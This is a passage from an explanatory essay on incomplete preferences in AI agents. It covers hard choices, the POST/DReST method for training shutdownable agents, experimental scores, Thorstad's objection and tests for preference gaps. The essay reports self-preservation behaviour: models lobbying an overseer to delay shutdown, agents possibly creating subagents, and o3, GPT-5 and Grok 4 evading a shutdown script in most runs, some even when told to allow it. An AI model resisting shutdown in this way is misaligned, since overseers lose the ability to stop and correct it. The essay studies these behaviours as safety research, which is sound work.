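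Arbitrary picking avoids this danger and is fast, easy and perhaps fair, but Wang thinks it inappropriate for some serious choices. He adds that randomising cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, so AI agents would have to resolve hard choices themselves if they should ever be accountable for them. He admits that this is a big "if". People can still be accountable for using a lottery. If the trustees let their software toss a coin, the clinic's patients can ask them to justify that decision.

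In a 2024 essay that Wang discusses, Chang argues that machines that share our values and choose for us should face hard choices too, and that a machine facing one should stop and wait for human input. She cites the philosopher Bryce Goodman, who argued in 2021 that hard choices put a "hard limit" on decision-making AI. Wang thinks Chang and Goodman raise an important question but criticises how they apply Chang's theory to machines.

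One criticism of Chang and Goodman is that they say too little about the technology. Chang doesn't specify whether she means language models or systems that make choices directly, such as the planner in a self-driving car. Goodman covers only supervised learning and reinforcement learning though, as Wang acknowledges, Goodman was writing before ChatGPT. Both could answer that Wang's broader argument about optimisation reaches much the same conclusion as theirs.

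Wang also asks why machines should have to identify hard choices when nobody required this of older software. Chang could use Wang's own answer, that a fixed exchange rate misrepresents people who don't have one. Wang adds that AI systems often have more general tasks and less direct supervision than older programs, which makes the misrepresentation matter more.

Wang's doubt about applying theories of practical reason to machines also counts against Chang, who defines hard choices in terms of practical reasons. A self-driving car may reliably avoid pedestrians, but Wang denies that it does so for a reason, because that would require intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things. This is a problem for the claim that a machine itself faces hard choices, but less of a problem for Chang's advice to stop and ask. The grant software needs only to detect cases in which the trustees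 would find their reasons inconclusive, just as a smoke alarm can detect smoke without understanding fire.

Wang complains that neither of them offers a constructive proposal. Stopping for human input is at least a rule for what to do after detecting a hard choice, and his ensemble could detect such choices. He is right that the rule won't work everywhere, since a car can't wait while its passenger deliberates, but a foundation can usually wait for its next board meeting. In the earlier example with clinic grants of $5,000 to $15,000, the software would refer about a fifth of its choices to the trustees if its exchange rates ran from 0.9 to 1.1. With rates from 0.5 to 2, it would refer them all, so there would be little point in using it.

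Deferring doesn't make the choice easier for the trustees. They need to be able to answer that they have no preference, and then either toss a coin or tell the software to.

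## Train such an agent and measure its preferences

The designs so far put gaps into software by hand, for example by giving it two reward models that disagree. But developers train most capable AI systems by rewarding good results, so anyone who wants such a system to have gaps needs a reward that produces them and a test that detects them. Thornley and several collaborators have worked out a method in detail. They want gaps only to keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

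### Preferences only between histories of the same length

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) call their target Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Suppose the grant software may shut down in June or in December. It would prefer paying out $30,000 by December to paying out $20,000 by December, but it would have no preference between either of these and paying out $10,000 before shutting down in June.

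An extra $10,000 by December doesn't make the software prefer December to June, so these preferences contain gaps by the reasoning behind the small improvement test.

Thornley and colleagues define an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. This behavioural definition makes preferences easy to measure, but if an agent has a preferential gap between two options and picks the same one every time out of habit, it counts as having a preference.

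In practice, an agent can rarely choose exactly when it will shut down, but it can change the odds. Suppose the director is equally likely to switch the software off in June, after it has paid out $10,000, or in December, after $30,000. The software can raise the chance of lasting until December to 90% by spending $500 of the grant money on lobbying her. Its expected payout then rises from $20,000 to $27,500, so an agent that maximised expected payout would spend the money. But the software would then pay out less whenever it was shut down, $9,500 instead of $10,000 by June or $29,500 instead of $30,000 by December.

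Thornley and colleagues expect a capable agent that satisfies POST to refuse to pay. They say an agent that paid would be like a person who freely decides something by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They think training would probably remove such self-defeating behaviour, but call their arguments somewhat speculative. Like proponents of the coherence argument, they predict that capable agents will stop wasting resources, but here the prediction favours an agent with gaps in its preferences.

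### A reward for varying the length

To train agents towards POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same situation many times in a series of runs, and earns less for a length the more often it has already chosen it. For collecting a coin of value c in run number i, the reward is

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

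N is the number of earlier runs of the same length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the greatest value of coins the agent could collect at that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short one four times in a row. If it chooses the short one again, it gets 0.9² = 0.81 times the ordinary reward, and if it chooses the long one, it gets 0.9⁻², or about 1.23 times. The experimenters ensure that the agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between the lengths on purpose. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected return randomises evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at whichever length comes up, as long as the series has more than one run.

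Over a whole series, then, the best-trained agent maximises a single number, and its gaps appear only in choices between single runs. Whether it counts as a maximiser again depends on how outcomes are described. The training also has a practical weakness, because an agent that could read records of its earlier runs would get more reward by alternating. The trainers therefore have to keep those records from it.

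Two scores measure the results. With L for the length of a run and C for the value of the coins collected, they are

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l),

where the sums run over the possible lengths and the maximum is over all policies. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

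### Results on boards and in language models

The first experiments used gridworlds, which are small boards that an agent crosses one square at a time. In the main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time and take the coin worth 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the best coin they could reach in either case. Both kinds scored close to the maximum on Usefulness, and they learned to collect coins at about the same speed over 131,072 runs.

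Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same reward. Developers could rarely arrange this exactly outside a gridworld, so Thornley and colleagues removed the division and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A Neutrality of 0.5 means a split of about 89 to 11 between short and long runs, so agents at that level still randomise but strongly favour one length.

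Each of these agents learned a single board, so the experimenters had to combine the choices of separately trained agents to show that the lack of preference wasn't indifference. This limits the evidence for gaps. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many boards with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on boards they hadn't seen. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice questions about coins and shutdown buttons. A later version of the paper used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a wider range of tasks.

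The table gives the test scores. The baseline for the boards is agents trained on an ordinary reward, and the baseline for each of the two larger language models is the same model before DReST training.

| System | Usefulness, comparison | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, comparison | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on new boards | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C on new boards | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
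| Qwen3-8B on new tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on new tasks | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.999 |

The gridworld agents trained with the ordinary reward did better on the training boards but worse on new ones. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this and suggest that randomising may keep an agent from memorising its training boards.

The small Llama model gives better evidence of a gap than the first gridworld agents, because a single model answered all the questions. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the long run with the better coin 436 times and the short run with the best coin available there 564 times. It never chose the long run with the worse coin. Its choices between the long and short runs stayed close to even as the better coin's advantage varied across questions. An indifferent agent would have chosen the long run whenever its coin was worth more.

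These results show that DReST can produce gaps, but a different test is needed to show whether the gaps stop an agent from giving something up to avoid shutdown. In the first version, Cullen and colleagues gave the small model 100 questions in which it could influence a human overseer to raise its chance of a longer run. A model trained on the ordinary reward chose to do so 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. But with two options, a model would score about 50% if training had merely made it answer at random.

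The later experiment largely deals with this problem. It gave the two larger models 500 choices like the lobbying example, in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. Before DReST training, Qwen gave the influencing option an average probability of 0.62, and Llama gave it 0.42. After training, Qwen's average was 0.30 and Llama's was 0.23. Random answering would have moved both towards 0.5. Neither model had been trained on choices between lotteries, so some of what they learned from outcomes that were certain carried over to risk.

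Control questions make the result for Llama harder to interpret. An agent that compares outcomes length by length should influence shutdown when doing so improves the score at every length. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown in that case, and was split almost evenly when influence carried no penalty. Llama was reluctant in both cases. It may have learned to avoid options that change the time of shutdown. That rule is perhaps safe, but it differs from the one the theory predicts.

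A probability of 0.30 would also be too high for an agent that acts repeatedly. If it had ten independent opportunities to give something up for a later shutdown, it would have about a 97% chance of taking at least one. Influencing shutdown was the model's most likely answer on fewer than 1% of the questions, so a developer could make the model always give its most likely answer. But the model would then also stop randomising between lengths, and the researchers define its lack of preference by that randomising.

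POST doesn't rule out every way of surviving a shutdown either. A reply in the discussion under the later version concedes that an agent satisfying POST would create subagents if doing so looked good enough at every trajectory length. It adds that perfect copies would share the original's preferences, and that the agent wouldn't go to extra trouble to hide its subagents, so people would probably notice them.

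### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Usefulness fails to capture a loss of performance. On the main board described above, an agent that always presses the button gets a coin worth 3, while the DReST agent averages about 2.5. Both can score 1 on Usefulness because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. If the button gave access to a coin worth 1,000, the DReST agent would still skip the button half the time.

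Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion, which says that you shouldn't pay your taxes because you will be richer if you don't, whether or not you go to jail. The argument fails because paying affects whether you go to jail. Similarly, an agent that satisfies POST does its best for each run length but ignores the benefit of a longer run.

The loss in coins has no upper limit, but an agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths still collects at least half of the most it could have. In the lobbying example, refusing to spend $500 costs the foundation $7,500 in expected grants.

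Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that Usefulness isn't the same as ordinary usefulness. They didn't score agents by total coins because the best agent would then always press the button, and so prefer longer runs. They also cite Thornley's argument that an agent that never gives anything up to change its shutdown time acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect that time. Such an agent could still choose good grants and pay them promptly. They plan to test this claim.

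The reply seems adequate for jobs in which someone else is responsible for keeping the agent running. It works less well for a delivery robot that has to spend time recharging, or for software that has to renew its own licence. The foundation could renew the licence itself, but some of the agent's usefulness would then depend on people doing that work.

More broadly, Thorstad argues that these drawbacks may not be worth accepting. He says existing theorems and experiments don't show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down, unless one adds assumptions about how little it cares about human wishes. He compares an agent's response to a shutdown request with that of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. In his view, the preference that matters is the one the agent has after the request. Thornley and his collaborators, by contrast,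 intend POST as protection against agents whose other preferences have gone wrong. Its value therefore depends on whether it is easier to instil than good preferences in general. They think it is, because the rule is simple and anyone can observe the length of a run, but they haven't yet compared how reliably POST and good preferences carry over to new situations.

### What a forced choice hides

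The DReST experiments start from a known target. It is harder to find out what preferences a person or an existing system has, and the usual forced choice between two answers can't record a gap in those preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that, as a result, a person with such a gap looks boundedly rational to the learner, meaning rational only within the limits of her abilities.

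A trustee with a gap between the library grant (A) and the clinic grant (B) makes choices that break rules a strict preference should obey. Suppose she picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday. If each pick expresses a strict preference, she violates asymmetry, which says that nobody prefers A to B and also B to A. A learner could instead take her mixed choices to show no preference. But then she violates negative transitivity, which says that if X isn't preferred to Y, and Y isn't preferred to Z, then X isn't preferred to Z. She doesn't prefer an improved library grant (A+) to B, or B to A, but she does prefer A+ to A.

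Suppose the trustee answers each question 100 times and we train a reward model on her answers. A common type of reward model gives every option a score and predicts that the probability of choosing X over Y is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is X's score minus Y's.

| Question | Her answers | Best-fitting reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A? | A+ 100% | A+ 82% |
| A+ or B? | A+ 50% | A+ 68% |
| B or A? | B 50% | B 68% |

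The model can't match all three rows because it has only one scale. The best fit puts the clinic exactly halfway between the two library grants. The model therefore represents the trustee as slightly preferring A+ to B and B to A, and sometimes making mistakes. Software that maximised the learned score would always choose A+ over B and B over A. More answers of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would only reduce the uncertainty around the same scores.

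Adding "I can't compare these" to the form helps if it is a separate answer from "these are equally good". People may still use either answer to avoid thinking, and a language model may pick one because it sounds modest, so the answers are worth checking against actual choices.

### A repeated-choice test

A tester can offer the same few pairs many times, in fresh sessions and with the options shuffled. The rows below show what five kinds of agent would do. B+ is the clinic grant with another $500.

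| Agent | A over B | A+ over B | A over B+ | A+ over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, no errors | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gap, tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Indifferent, frequent errors | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| New exchange rate in each session | 50% | 75% | 26% | 100% |
| Always takes the first option listed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first column can't distinguish any of them. The most important comparison is between the second column and the last. If A and B have the same score and the agent makes errors at random, it should choose A+ over B as often as it chooses A+ over A. An agent with a gap almost always chooses A+ over A, but chooses A+ over B only about half the time. The last column also shows whether an agent is ignoring the $500.

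The agent in the fourth row is the hardest to tell from one with a gap. In each session it picks a value for a clinic dollar, anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 library dollars, and then maximises. Its preferences are complete at any given moment but change between sessions. If the range were much wider, it would choose A+ over B only slightly more than half the time. Larger improvements help distinguish the two agents. As the library grant rises from $10,000 to $11,000, this agent chooses it more and more often, whereas an agent with a gap between those amounts keeps choosing it half the time until the gap ends.

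With 100 repetitions, a true rate of 50% will usually produce a result between 40% and 60%. That is precise enough to tell the second row from the fourth, but not reliably from the third. To separate the second and third rows, the tester needs the last column or more repetitions. Even a large sample can't detect a gap that the agent always settles in favour of the clinic, so the tester would also need the earlier check with a small fee.

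### What language models' answers and actions show

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made language models choose which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs of described outcomes. They then fitted each model's answers with a utility for every outcome plus some random variation. These utilities fitted the answers of larger, more capable models better than those of smaller ones. Preference cycles also became rarer with scale, appearing in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes in the largest models.

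The low rate of cycles is evidence of order in the answers. If a model tossed a fair coin for each of three pairs, its choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. The rate would be the same for a model that always chose A+ over A but had a gap between A and B, and tossed a coin for A against B and for A+ against B. So widespread gaps that the models settled at random would be hard to reconcile with so few cycles.

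But the method is poorly suited to testing completeness. It gives the model no way to decline a comparison, and the fitted utilities represent a gap in its preferences as a near tie. A model that settles such gaps by a consistent habit, perhaps learned from typical human answers, will look like a maximiser. The answers can also depend on the form of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that leading models' expressed preferences are highly unstable across presentation formats.

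The study also concerns answers to separate questions, as do the DReST results on language models, for which the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each listed option without letting it write a reply or act. None of these models faced the consequences of an earlier choice, so we can't tell from the results whether a model would swap A for B and then B for A−. The gridworld agents do act over several moves, but on boards far simpler than a foundation's accounts. The team plans to test language models operating computers and websites.

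The shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad also examines, comes closer to testing an agent at work. Thirteen models solved maths problems one at a time, running a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, they received a notice that the next use of the command would start a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept themselves running and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Under the behavioural definition, this is close to a preference for staying on.

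Yet the preference changed with the instructions. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of the behaviour may therefore have come from unclear instructions about which task took priority. To find out whether a model has a gap between stopping and continuing, an experimenter would have to keep the instructions fixed and vary how much work the model could finish at each length.
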